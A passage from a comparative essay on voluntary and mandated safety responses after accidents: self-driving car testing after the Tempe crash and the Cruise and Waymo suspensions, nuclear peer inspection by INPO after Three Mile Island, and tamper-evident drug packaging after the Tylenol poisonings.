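Other companies in Pennsylvania used two-person crews as well. The state published testing guidance in July 2018, and the officials who wrote it told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had significantly influenced them. For tests above 25 mph, the guidance called for either a second person in the front or extra training for a single operator. By late 2019, all six developers testing in the state had two people in every car, although the guidance allowed one. All six had also obtained a state permit that no law required because, officials said, it served as a stamp of approval. These practices come closer to a voluntary safety norm than anything else that followed the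 crash. But the NTSB did not say how many of the six had used two operators before Tempe, so the crash may be only part of the reason.

Published safety self-assessments spread less widely. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, had been encouraging developers to submit them since 2017. Uber published its first in November 2018. A year later only 16 developers had published one, while 62 had held permits to test in California at the start of 2019. The NTSB found that the reports varied considerably in detail and topics, and recommended that NHTSA require and evaluate them. Eight years after the crash, the developer Motional still called its report a *Voluntary Safety Self Assessment* (2026) and included a disclaimer that it might not fully match the company's current practices.

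The industry created one new institution, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC). SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, announced it in April 2019 with Ford, General Motors and Toyota (AASHTO Journal, *SAE to Lead New Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium*). Uber's self-driving division joined in August (Symonds, 2019, *Uber ATG joins SAE's Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium*). By December, Daimler, Honda and Volkswagen had also joined, and the group had issued its first written practice, on how to select, train and oversee the safety operators of test cars (AVSC, 2019, *The Volkswagen Group Joins Expanding List of Automakers and Ride Share Operators*).

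SAE had published guidelines on training and overseeing test operators in 2015, three years before the crash, so Uber's failures in this area were not due to a lack of written advice. Announcements from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC) describe shared information and agreed documents but do not mention inspecting members for compliance. The consortium's membership has also changed. AVSC's *Consortium Works to Advance Safer Testing, Development, and Deployment of Automated Vehicles* (2023) names Waymo, which was absent from the 2019 list, but not Ford or Toyota, two of the three founding car makers.

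Most of these practices assumed somebody was in the car. Once a company removes the driver, rules about crews and attention cameras apply only to its remaining test vehicles. Waymo, for instance, still tests with what it calls trained autonomous specialists. Staff in a remote centre take over part of the job of watching the car, and in November 2023 the AVSC issued a practice for this remote assistance. In a letter that Senator Markey's office published, Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, says its remote assistance conforms to the practice. Aurora also says it led the work on defining remote assistance, so conforming probably took it little effort.

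Before removing the driver, Aurora had to satisfy itself that its trucks were acceptably safe with nobody behind the wheel. It did this with a safety case, a structured set of claims and evidence. Aurora says that for years it was the only company to publish the framework behind its safety case. Companies have therefore kept the self-assessments and the consortium's written practices after removing the driver, but a driverless car doesn't have the second person in the front seat, who was the most direct remedy for what went wrong in Tempe.

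### Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in 2026

By 2023 some companies were carrying paying passengers in cars without a driver. On 2 October that year, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about twenty feet. She survived with serious injuries. On 24 October the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to operate without drivers. It said the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented information about their safety. Two days later Cruise halted its driverless cars across the country. Its chief executive resigned in November, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the cost of expansion.

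Cruise's main competitors kept operating. Waymo continued its service in San Francisco. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, was carrying passengers in Foster City, California, and in Las Vegas when it joined the AVSC on 7 November, five weeks after the accident. The consortium's announcement that day listed Cruise as a member and did not mention the crash or the suspension.

Three differences from 2018 could each explain why no competitor paused. Cruise was accused of misleading the regulator, so competitors could easily regard the affair as Cruise's own problem. They also now had passengers as well as test programmes, which made stopping harder. And the accident, though serious, did not kill anyone.

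On 19 May 2026 a Waymo passenger posted video of a ride in which, he said, the car had "blasted through cones" in a construction zone and sped away from the police. SFist (2026) reported his account and Waymo's reply that its cars safely pass through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. Two days later Waymo suspended freeway rides nationwide while it updated its software for construction zones and flooded roads. It also paused all service in Atlanta, according to Reuters' *Waymo suspends freeway rides, pauses Atlanta operations amid safety fixes* (2026).

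After Waymo resumed freeway service, three of its cars drove into a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and a separate incident on Highway 280 involved highway patrol vehicles. On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an imminent hazard to public safety. It noted that the incursions had continued despite a restriction and corrective steps after similar incidents in May (Technopolis News, 2026, *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide*). The DMV's mention of a restriction leaves some doubt about whether the May suspension was entirely voluntary.

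The order applies only in California and lasts until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo chose to extend the pause to its other freeway markets, which *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists as Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Rides on ordinary streets continued everywhere.

Press accounts of the two suspensions mention no competitor that took its own cars off the freeways in response. In May, Reuters described Tesla and Zoox as stepping up their efforts. This is limited evidence of indifference, because a company without driverless cars on freeways had nothing to suspend, and the incidents were much less serious than a death. Still, in all three episodes, the company whose car had failed suspended more of its operations than any government required, while its competitors suspended theirs rarely or not at all.

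### Why Toyota and Nvidia paused and Waymo did not

A company has good reason to stop testing if its cars might contain the fault that has just killed someone. Of the two competitors that paused voluntarily, Nvidia had only a loose technical link to Uber. It sold chips for Uber's cars, but its own self-driving platform was not in the car that crashed. Huang justified the pause as good engineering practice whatever the cause turned out to be. Toyota did not mention any shared equipment. Its tests resembled Uber's mainly in having a person at the wheel to supervise the self-driving system, as nearly every developer's did.

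Aptiv had a closer connection, because it made the radar and camera for the Volvo's standard safety system. It told reporters that Uber had disabled that system. "We don't want people to be confused," its spokesman said. Mobileye, which supplied Aptiv, ran its own software on the police video of the crash and announced that the software had detected Herzberg about a second before impact. Both companies were trying to keep Uber's accident from damaging their reputations. A technical link to the accident evidently gave suppliers a reason to comment publicly, but not necessarily to suspend work.

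Dependence on self-driving cars for revenue fits the record of who paused better. In 2018 most of that revenue was still in the future, but some companies depended on it much more than others. Nvidia and Toyota, which both paused, earned their money from chips and ordinary cars, and could keep developing their systems away from public roads. A pause would have hurt Waymo far more, since self-driving cars were its whole business and it had promised a commercial service within months. But Ford, Nissan, BMW and General Motors also earned their money from ordinary cars, and they did not stop. Having little to lose seems to make a voluntary pause possible, but it does not seem to be enough to bring one about.

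Confidence in its own safety record, which Waymo professed, would explain its decision to keep driving as well as commercial interest would. Waymo was both the most confident company and the one with the most to lose from stopping, so its behaviour cannot show which mattered more. Its statement doesn't settle the question either, because a company that carried on for commercial reasons would also say that its technology was better. Ford offers a small test, because it kept driving without claiming that its cars would have avoided the crash. It said only that it did not yet have the facts, which was equally true of Toyota when it stopped.

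Boston's request halted work at two companies in the city, as many as paused voluntarily across the rest of the industry. With only two voluntary pauses as evidence, none of the three explanations can account for which companies stopped in 2018, though the cost of pausing best explains which ones could afford to.

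## How an alarmed industry builds lasting peer inspection

The pauses in road testing after the Tempe crash lasted weeks or months. By contrast, American nuclear utilities responded to Three Mile Island by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which was still inspecting their plants more than thirty years later. Its main method is *peer evaluation*, in which specialists from the industry inspect one firm's operations.

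### What the investigators blamed

Before dawn on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of Three Mile Island's second reactor stopped. The reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The operators had no clear sign that the valve was open. They thought the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water, and part of the core melted.

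In its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, the Kemeny Commission agreed that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. But it refused to call operator error the fundamental cause, because the operators' training had been "greatly deficient" for anything except normal running. Physics Today reported that the commission also blamed unclear operating procedures and organisations' failure to learn from earlier incidents. One of these was the 1977 near miss at Davis-Besse.

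Federal rules had set low standards for operators. According to *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry*, a candidate needed a high-school education and two years' work in power plants, only one of which had to be at a nuclear plant, and could pass the licensing exam with 70 percent. John Kemeny later recalled that a manufacturer's head of training was proudest of having banned engineers from teaching operators, on the grounds that "engineers can't talk so that people can understand them" (MIT Technology Review's *Sustainable Energy*).

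The commission was equally critical of the people above the operators. It found the NRC so preoccupied with licensing new plants that it had not put safety first. In the chapter *Attitudes and Practices*, it described a "mindset" of concentrating on equipment and assuming that operators could only improve matters. It concluded that preventing another such accident would take fundamental changes in organisation and procedures and, above all, in the attitudes of the NRC and the industry. It is easier for a regulator to order a utility to install a new gauge than to make its managers take safety more seriously, and the utilities hoped to change managers' attitudes themselves.

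### How the utilities set up INPO

In October 1979 the commission recommended that the industry develop its own standards of excellence, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*. The utilities had already started work. That autumn John Selby, chief executive of a Michigan utility, said in *The Electric Industry's Response to Current Events* that it had been obvious at once that nuclear power was "on trial, probably for its life", and he described the utilities' plans.

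The committee that the chief executives had formed in April organised a three-part response. *Industry response to Three Mile Island* (1979) lists the parts as a technical centre to analyse the accident, INPO to improve the running of plants, and a mutual insurance scheme to share the financial risk. The technical centre soon identified about two dozen contributing factors. If almost any one of them had been slightly different, the reactor would have escaped damage. Selby warned against trying to correct all of them, because some remedies would interfere with others. He thought regulators were inclined to make this mistake.

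INPO was to set standards, inspect plants and accredit training. Selby stressed that it would help utilities help themselves and would not take over their management. By the end of 1980, every American utility that operated or was building a nuclear plant had joined. Selby had expected INPO to need about 200 staff, but by 1985 it had more than 400 and an annual budget of $44 million (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, *Learning by Accident?*, 1996).

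The fullest study of INPO is *Hostages of Each Other* by the political scientist Joseph Rees, who conducted well over a hundred interviews. He describes the industry's safety practices before the accident as appalling and the later success of self-regulation as surprising. The book's title echoes the founding chairman's remark about hostages, which explains why a well-run utility would pay for inspections of a badly run one. Rees calls the result "communitarian regulation", meaning that the members formed a community with its own "industrial morality" and enforced it on one another.

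That community took time to form. Wallace, a former nuclear utility executive, recalls in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* (2011) that some members challenged the institute during its first five years. In response, a group of senior executives reviewed the institute and gave it more authority.

### How INPO inspects and rates a plant

INPO keeps its reports confidential, but some of its papers on the Peach Bottom plant became public through the NRC, and they show how an inspection worked in the 1980s.

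A team of INPO staff and peer evaluators from other plants visits the site, watches people work, and compares what it sees with written objectives. One objective was that managers and supervisors should monitor plant activities to improve performance. At Peach Bottom in 1985, inspectors found that managers were not involved enough in daily work and recommended that they observe operations more often. An INPO review differs from a legal inspection because no rule sets how often a manager should walk through the plant. According to Wallace, companies help develop the standards, but INPO makes the final decision.

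The team then presents its findings at an exit meeting, which the utility's chief executive attends. INPO also gives the plant an overall rating from 1, the best, to 5. It returns sooner than usual to plants with poor ratings and sends smaller teams between those visits to check on progress. If a company still does not improve, INPO can take the matter to its board.

Other chief executives see the rating, though the public never does. Every member company takes part in INPO's annual conference, where the institute's president has shown executives how each plant scored. The head of the worst-rated utility sits among people who know how poorly its plant scored and whose own reactors might close if that plant has an accident.

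Insurance adds financial pressure. It can also make a company less careful, because someone else pays for part of the damage. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, an article mainly about AI companies, Trout (2025) argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to make its customers careful outweigh this effect. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) is a mutual, so the utilities it insures own it and bear one another's losses. As a condition of insurance, NEIL asked Philadelphia Electric to have INPO send NEIL every evaluation of the company's reactors, and the company agreed in November 1984. Wallace says that a plant's rating affects both its premium and its coverage.

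INPO's work on training was more public. In 1982 Congress told the NRC to address training. The National Academies' *The Regulatory Environment* reports that the NRC let INPO write the criteria and accredit each utility's training programme, and only reviewed how INPO did this. Between 1979 and 1989 the industry's training staff grew eightfold, while the number of operating plants grew by two-thirds. The utilities went from 12 full-scale control-room simulators in 1979 to 71 by 1988.

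INPO cannot fine a utility or revoke its licence, but the NRC can, and a utility that ignored its peers always faced that possibility.

### Peach Bottom, 1984 to 1988

Philadelphia Electric belonged to INPO and admitted its inspectors, but for years it failed to correct the problems they found. Outsiders rarely see this kind of defection. They can in this case because INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the whole history in a confidential letter to the company's board on 11 January 1988, and Austin (1988), an executive at the company, forwarded the letter to the NRC with a reply.

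In a December 1984 evaluation, INPO found that performance at Peach Bottom was declining. Managers and supervisors were unwilling to confront poor work, partly because they believed head office might overrule them. A year later, the inspectors recorded 431 shortfalls, 141 of them in staff performance, according to Three Mile Island Alert's *Peach Bottom Chronology*. Some workers were reading unauthorised material on duty. INPO gave the plant its lowest rating, and Pate told the chief executive, James Everett, that standards were "unacceptably low". The company's managers were so defensive at the exit meeting that INPO sent Everett a special letter. In April 1986, Pate went to Philadelphia to speak privately with the two top executives.

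The NRC was giving similar warnings. In June 1986 it criticised the plant's "sloppy work practices" and "sense of complacency", and in November its chairman met Everett. In the meantime the plant had improved slightly, and INPO raised its rating to 4.

In late 1986 the company hired six engineers from General Electric and assigned them to the shifts to make the operators more professional. The operators resented them. The engineers told management how the operators were behaving, but nothing changed, so they told the NRC. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty.

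Witnesses interviewed by the company also described video games, rubber-band fights and paper-ball fights in the control room. One said that everyone there had once been asleep.

At the company's request, INPO formed a panel of five people from the industry to advise on recovery. But the company did not properly consult the panel before sending the NRC a recovery plan that put most of the blame on the operators. In August 1987 INPO told a committee of the company's board that the plan might well persuade the NRC to allow a restart, but that the improvements would probably not last because head office had not changed. The executives still told the NRC's commissioners in September that the problems lay mainly at the plant, which the commissioners did not accept. INPO inspected the plant again that month and returned it to the lowest rating. When the inspectors presented their findings on the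 corporate organisation in October, Everett asked, in effect, why they were telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

In his letter of January 1988, Pate called the affair "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He pointed out that operators, supervisors and the plant manager had lost their posts, while apparently nobody at head office had been held to account. He argued that one new senior executive from outside would not be enough if the managers around that person stayed the same. He also asked Everett to send copies to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC.

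Austin replied that the letter raised "no new substantive issues". He also wrote that the chief executive accepted full responsibility, and that the company had hired 29 people from outside and was looking for an outsider to run its nuclear operations. Walker reports that INPO's pressure eventually led the board to replace Everett. In September 1988 the NRC (1988) described its fine on the company as the largest ever for a utility, and it had also fined some of the company's employees.

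INPO had diagnosed the trouble more than two years before the shutdown, but its warnings, its ratings and Pate's visit did not correct it. Pate's long chronology mentions no action in that time by the insurer, NEIL, which was entitled to INPO's evaluations. Correcting the trouble took contractors willing to report what they had seen and a regulator with the power to close the plant. INPO was more effective after the shutdown, when the reactors were earning nothing and the company needed approval to restart. It insisted that senior executives were at fault and bypassed them to appeal to the board. If Pate judged the NRC correctly, the plant might have restarted under much the same management without INPO's intervention.

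### Did the plants become safer?

In *Implementing Externally Induced Innovations*, Alfred Marcus (1988) studied how plants responded to one of the NRC's demands after the accident, that newly licensed plants employ five full-time engineers to study safety incidents and report to someone outside the plant's chain of command. Marcus and his team examined documents from 13 plants and conducted 80 interviews in 1982. They classified five plants as "rule-bound" for doing little more than the NRC specified, and eight as "autonomous" for adapting the idea to their own circumstances or adopting it without being required to.

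The rule-bound plants averaged 34 incidents caused by human error in 1982, while the autonomous plants averaged 11. The rule-bound plants had also started with worse records, averaging 93 incidents of all kinds in 1981, compared with 49 at the autonomous plants. Marcus concluded that a poor record leads a plant to follow rules mechanically, which keeps its record poor. At two of these plants, the safety engineers worked in a temporary building in the car park and needed visitors' badges to get in. One plant manager pointed to a huge stack of their recommendations and held his thumb and forefinger a quarter of an inch apart to show how many he had acted on.

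The study supports the idea behind INPO's method, which was to ask plants for excellence where a regulator asks for compliance, though it did not test INPO itself. The evidence is thin because the study covered only thirteen plants, the researchers grouped them by their own judgement, and some plants report incidents more readily than others. The interviews also took place in the same year as the incidents Marcus counted, so mechanical rule-following may have been a symptom of bad management rather than a cause of errors. The findings also don't imply that a weak plant should have more freedom. Peach Bottom's managers had plenty of discretion and used it to put off changes.

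David and colleagues had much more data. They followed 47 plants from 1976 to 1991, a total of 5,349 periods of operation, and measured the risk of an unplanned outage. Most such outages begin with a "scram", a rapid emergency shutdown that strains the equipment and gives other things a chance to fail. The researchers used a proportional hazards model, a method that medical researchers use to study survival times. For plant *k* in period *j*, the risk of an unplanned outage after *t* days of running is

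$$h(t) = \lambda_0(t)\,e^{\alpha_{kj} + x\beta}$$

Here $\lambda_0(t)$ is the pattern common to all plants, in which the risk is high just after a restart, falls, and rises again after a long run. The term $x\beta$ adjusts for circumstances such as the time since the last refuelling. The remaining term, $\alpha_{kj}$, measures how risky a given plant was in a given period, and the researchers compared it across three periods.

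| Period | Average risk of an unplanned outage (1976–79 = 1) | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1976–79 | 1.00 | – |
| 1980–85 | 0.80 | 0.73 to 0.87 |
| 1986–91 | 0.51 | 0.46 to 0.56 |

The risk had roughly halved by the late 1980s, with most of the fall coming after 1985. Twelve of the 15 plants with the highest risk before the accident improved by a statistically significant amount, compared with three of the 15 with the lowest risk. The two Peach Bottom reactors showed no significant improvement.

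This is compatible with Marcus's expectation that the gap between strong and weak plants would widen, because he was writing about the short run and had data only up to 1982. Over the following decade the weak plants partly caught up, although the riskiest plant in the sample was still more than eight times as likely to have an unplanned outage as the safest.

Two features of the results suggest that the reforms after Three Mile Island made a difference. Plants usually improve more slowly as they age, but these improved faster in their second decade. The plants that inspectors would have concentrated on also improved the most. Some of the improvement at the worst plants could be due to chance, since extreme results tend to move back towards the average. David and colleagues considered this unlikely, because risk did not rise at the plants where it had been unusually low.

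They acknowledge a serious weakness in their measure. Before the accident, the other reactor at Three Mile Island had the lowest risk of unplanned outages in the sample, even though it had the same valve flaw as the reactor that melted.

Later figures look even better. Wallace reports that a typical plant had seven automatic scrams a year in the 1980s and none by 2011, and that radiation exposure had fallen to a sixth of its earlier level. Plants produced 91 percent of the electricity they could have produced at full power, up from 63 percent, though this measures productivity more than safety. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Maintenance* links part of the rise to a 1996 NRC rule that encouraged utilities to do maintenance while the reactor was running. As a result, they sometimes take safety equipment out of service when they might need it. Scrams also cost money, so utilities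 might have reduced them without pressure from their peers.

### Secrecy

Critics object that the public cannot check what INPO does. In 1986 people living near Peach Bottom could not have known that the industry's own inspectors had just given the plant their lowest rating. INPO's defenders answer that secrecy makes inspections honest. If every finding could appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit, managers would hide their problems, and inspectors would hesitate to write frankly about another company. This is plausible, and the bluntness of the Peach Bottom papers supports it, but the case also shows that a company can be just as defensive in private.

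Private inspection may also give the regulator an excuse to do less. In the late 1980s a panel of the National Academies observed that the NRC was leaving more of training and management to the industry. The panel asked whether this was wise and how the public could still have a say, and knew of no research that answered either question. The POGO report *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) took its title from an NRC official's complaint that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". POGO, a watchdog group, counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that plants had still not made, some of them for problems that the NRC had officially resolved as early as 1978. Most of its examples concern equipment, whereas INPO was founded to improve how people run plants, so they are better evidence of failings at the NRC than at INPO. But trusting the industry's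 inspectors may well make a regulator weaker.

### Davis-Besse, 2002

The most damaging case against INPO involves Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant that had narrowly escaped a serious accident in 1977. In March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle on top of the reactor discovered a football-sized hole in its steel lid. Boric acid from the cooling water had leaked through the crack and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the high-pressure water. If it had burst, the reactor would have lost coolant rapidly.

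The leak had lasted for years. Rust and boric acid had collected on the lid, and rust particles had repeatedly clogged filters inside the containment building. The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, did not clean and inspect the whole lid. Neither INPO's visiting teams nor the NRC's permanent on-site inspectors recognised the danger. In late 2001 the NRC had drafted an order to shut the plant for an inspection, but then let it run until February. The agency's inspector general later found that concern about the cost to FirstEnergy had influenced that decision. The plant stayed shut for two years.

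The main criticism of INPO is that peer inspection failed at the kind of task it existed to do. The corrosion was a technical problem, but it grew because managers tolerated warning signs and put production first, and INPO had been inspecting for that kind of management since 1980. INPO's defenders can reply that the lining held, nobody was hurt, and the NRC's inspectors missed the damage as well. INPO also changed its approach, asking every member in November 2002 to examine itself for the same failings and publishing principles for a strong safety culture in 2004. These points don't answer the criticism, and because INPO and the NRC both failed, neither served as a check on the other.

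### INPO's effect or the regulator's?

INPO must share credit for any improvement with the NRC, whose plan after the accident contained more than a hundred items. The NRC increased its inspections, required utilities from 1984 to report every event that triggered a safety system, and closed several badly run plants for years. David and colleagues describe the reforms as led by the NRC and say they cannot tell from their results how much the reforms contributed. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* credits protesters and tougher regulation for the industry's safety culture, and argues that this culture declined when Congress weakened enforcement in the 1990s. By contrast, Pate and his successor Jim Ellis told the commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in August 2010 that self-regulation had transformed the industry, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety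 culture*. The oil companies later tried to copy the nuclear industry's self-regulation.

The outage figures don't show which of these accounts is right, because both INPO and the NRC were trying to reduce scrams. INPO's contribution is easier to see where the NRC had little power. The National Academies panel noted that federal regulation of how utilities organise and manage themselves was limited, but INPO could tell a board of directors that the company's senior executives were the problem, as it did at Philadelphia Electric.

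## How voluntary practice after drug disasters becomes law

The nuclear utilities ran peer inspections themselves for decades. Makers of nonprescription medicines also had a remedy after the Tylenol poisonings of 1982, sealed packaging, but the federal government made it compulsory in little more than five weeks. Writing a safety practice into law can make it permanent, but it also makes it hard to tell whether companies would have continued it voluntarily.

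### Sulfanilamide and thalidomide

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company dissolved sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent, and sold the liquid as a medicine. It killed more than a hundred people. The company had not checked whether the mixture was poisonous, and no law required it to. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the stock only because Massengill had called it an "elixir", which wrongly implied that it contained alcohol. A reform bill had been stalled in Congress since 1933. In June 1938, about eight months after the deaths, Congress required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

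Thalidomide, a German sedative that many women took for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in some 10,000 children worldwide. Its maker withdrew it in West Germany in November 1961. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept it off the American market by repeatedly asking for more evidence, although the company hoping to sell it there had given samples to more than a thousand doctors. In October 1962 Congress required manufacturers to prove that their drugs worked and researchers to get consent from people in drug trials. The effectiveness requirement had little to do with thalidomide, which did work as a sedative. Senator Estes Kefauver had been pressing for tighter drug laws since before the scandal, mainly because he thought prices were too high.

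Congress imposed both laws on an industry that had not agreed on any such practice beforehand. Some manufacturers tested new drugs on animals before 1938, but Massengill had not followed their example.

### The Tylenol recall

On 30 September 1982 the medical examiner of Cook County, Illinois, reported that people had died after taking Extra-Strength Tylenol capsules containing cyanide. Seven people in the Chicago area died within a few days. McNeil, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, made Tylenol.

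The FDA concluded that somebody had tampered with the capsules after they left the factory, most likely in shops. An Alaska Senate file that opens with a letter from Senator Ziegler (1983) records the agency's reasoning. Two plants, in Pennsylvania and Texas, had made the capsules in different months, yet all the deaths occurred in one area at almost the same time. Cyanide also begins to damage a gelatin capsule after six or seven days, and the poisoned capsules were only starting to deteriorate. The packaging met every federal requirement, but the bottles' snap-on caps and unsealed cardboard boxes had made tampering easy.

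McNeil recalled one batch immediately and a second the next day, but took longer to recall all the capsules, partly because the government advised against it. Moore (1982), in *The fight to save Tylenol*, reports that Johnson & Johnson's chairman, James Burke, favoured recalling all Extra-Strength capsules when he met the FBI and the FDA on 4 October. The FBI thought a recall would show the killer that one person could defeat a large company, and the FDA thought it might alarm people more than it reassured them. The next day, after somebody in California fell ill from Tylenol capsules containing strychnine, the FDA agreed to the recall. Johnson & Johnson recalled 31 million bottles, worth more than $100 million at retail.

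Tylenol's share of the American pain-reliever market fell from 35 percent to 7 percent, according to Time's *A Hard Decision to Swallow*. In Johnson & Johnson's own surveys, 87 percent of Tylenol users said they realised that the maker was not responsible, but 61 percent of people said they were unlikely to buy the capsules again, and half said the same about the tablets. The company needed a visible change to win customers back.

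On 11 November Johnson & Johnson announced that Tylenol capsules would return in a package with three seals: a glued box, a plastic band around the bottle's neck and foil over its mouth. By 1985 Tylenol again had 34 percent of the market.

### A federal rule in thirty-six days

Retail Brew's *Total recall* (2022) credits the crisis with introducing tamper-resistant packaging, which it calls a foreign concept at the time. In fact, some manufacturers already used it, and the government began work on a rule before Johnson & Johnson had a new package to show:

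- **4 October 1982:** Cook County required shops to sell nonprescription drugs only in sealed containers.
- **5 October:** The federal health secretary, Richard Schweiker, told the FDA to start drafting a national rule. Johnson & Johnson extended its recall to all Tylenol capsules the same day.
- **14 October:** The board of the Proprietary Association, the trade association for makers of nonprescription drugs, recommended a federal rule.
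- **5 November:** The FDA published the final rule.
- **11 November:** Johnson & Johnson announced Tylenol's return in the new package.

The trade association did much of the technical work. At the FDA's suggestion, it set up a committee on product security, and a group of packaging experts met on 7 and 11 October. The FDA adopted the board's recommended standard, which required each package to have an "indicator or barrier to entry" that would visibly show shoppers if somebody had opened it. The FDA also accepted the board's proposal that a label describe this feature, so that people would notice if it was missing.

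Manufacturers could choose how to make their packaging tamper-resistant. The FDA listed eleven acceptable methods, including film wrappers, blister packs and caps that break when opened. Capsules and liquids had to comply from 7 February 1983 and tablets from 5 May, and shops had until February 1984 to clear their old stock. The FDA left out skin creams, toothpaste and insulin because tampering with them was less likely or less dangerous.

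The FDA praised the industry's "commendable interest" in acting voluntarily, but said a binding rule was needed to make sure every manufacturer acted. It also wanted to prevent conflicting state and local laws. Its commissioner, Arthur Hull Hayes, told Congress on 15 October that such conflicts could make it impracticable to sell some medicines nationally. The federal rule therefore overrode any state or local rule that differed from it.

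The rule came only thirty-six days after the first reports, too soon to see how far sealed packaging would have spread voluntarily. According to Hamm's *An Economic Study of the New Tamper-Resistant Packaging Regulation* (1983), the FDA expected many manufacturers to adopt it even without a rule, and estimated that 10 to 30 percent of packages already complied. It put the cost at one or two cents a package. In May 1983 Hamm surveyed manufacturers and received 14 usable replies, none from small firms. The companies that planned to raise prices expected an average increase of 7.5 cents a package, so either their costs were higher than the FDA had predicted or they planned to charge more than the change cost them.

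What companies did later is better evidence that the large ones would have sealed their packages without a law. The rule required one protective feature, but by early 1986 Johnson & Johnson used three and other companies generally used two, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Jitters in drug industry over new Tylenol case may be short lived*. It is much less certain that small manufacturers would have done the same.

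### Who gave up capsules in 1986

The rule made it harder to open a package unnoticed, but anyone who got past the seals could still pull a capsule apart, replace the contents and close it again. Johnson & Johnson knew this in 1982. Burke later explained that the company had decided to seal the bottles, wait for a way to seal the capsules themselves and gradually move customers to "caplets", which are solid, capsule-shaped tablets (The Press, *Pain-killer sales stopped*, 1986).

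On 8 February 1986 Diane Elsroth, a 23-year-old from Peekskill, New York, died after taking two Tylenol capsules containing cyanide. Investigators found a second poisoned bottle five days later in a shop near the one that had sold the first. On 17 February Johnson & Johnson stopped selling all nonprescription capsules, a decision Elsroth's mother called "three years too late". The withdrawal was expected to cost $150 million.

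Time's *A Hard Decision to Swallow* reported that most other companies said they would keep their capsules. Many customers found them easier to swallow than tablets, and some wrongly believed they worked better. An analyst told The Christian Science Monitor that "not everyone can afford to abandon a $70 to $100 million product line". More tampering followed that year.

| Company | Tampering in 1986 | Decision about capsules |
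|---|---|---|
| Johnson & Johnson | Tylenol, February: one death | Dropped all nonprescription capsules |
| SmithKline Beckman | Contac, Teldrin and Dietac, March: no deaths | Brought back Contac and Teldrin capsules, dropped Dietac capsules |
| Bristol-Myers | Excedrin, June: two deaths | Dropped all nonprescription capsules |
| Warner-Lambert | – | Kept Sinutab and Benadryl capsules |

The person who tampered with SmithKline's capsules hoped to profit from a fall in the company's share price. SmithKline took Contac off the market for three months, then relaunched it as both caplets and capsules, with two bands around the middle of each capsule. Shops ordered about $20 million worth in the first days, and about 60 percent of the orders were for capsules, according to Citeline's *Bristol-Myers Discontinuing OTC Capsule Business With Plans to Introduce New Caplet Dosages*. SmithKline dropped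 the capsules of Dietac, a diet aid whose sales were already falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Contac Coming Back in Caplets*.

Bristol-Myers withdrew its capsules in the same week that Contac returned. The company gave up much less than Johnson & Johnson had, because more than 90 percent of the affected brands' customers already used tablets. It also said it would reconsider as capsule sealing improved.

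The two companies that gave up capsules altogether were those whose capsules had killed somebody that year. The cost in lost sales does not explain who left, since capsules had made up about 30 percent of Tylenol's sales. As with self-driving cars, the companies directly involved changed the most and their competitors mostly carried on. Time's *The Great Capsule Controversy* found in the summer of 1986 that most other manufacturers still did not intend to stop selling capsules, even after investigators found poison in capsules of Anacin-3 and Washington State banned most nonprescription capsules for 90 days.

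Johnson & Johnson lost some shelf space to competitors' capsules. Begley Drug, a Kentucky chain, planned to fill part of the gap with Sinutab and Midol capsules, according to Citeline's *McNeil Tylenol Caplet and Tablet Production Is Running Triple Time*. But Tylenol's customers returned faster than in 1982, and sales nearly recovered within months (Los Angeles Times' *Tylenol Scare Cited as J&J Reports Loss*). The company had caplets ready to replace the capsules and distributed coupons for free samples twice as quickly as before.

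### From sealed packages to sealed capsules

Methods of sealing capsules already existed in 1986, including a gelatin band across the join and a weld made with sound waves. Companies had been slow to use them, apparently because they thought a sealed bottle was enough. This time the law moved slowly, and it was 1989 before the FDA began to require two protective features on packages of two-piece capsules, or one if the capsules themselves were sealed. In February 1991, two people in Washington State died after taking fake Sudafed capsules filled with cyanide.

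The FDA's *Tamper-Evident Packaging Requirements for Over-The-Counter Human Drug Products* (1994) describes obvious signs of that tampering, which the victims had not noticed. The fake capsules were too large and had neither the company's logo nor the blue band that sealed the real ones, and somebody had cut the foil on the back of the pack. The FDA considered banning two-piece capsules but proposed that manufacturers seal all of them. It also proposed replacing "tamper-resistant" on labels with "tamper-evident" to remind people to check for tampering.

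By then the agency believed that manufacturers were sealing 38 of the roughly 50 products concerned. Sealing had spread to most of the market before any law required it, although the 1989 rule had encouraged it by letting companies that sealed their capsules use one fewer feature on the package. It also spread to products the drug rules did not cover. The president of Nature's Way, which sold mainly dietary supplements, said that pressure from customers and retailers had persuaded the company to seal its capsules.

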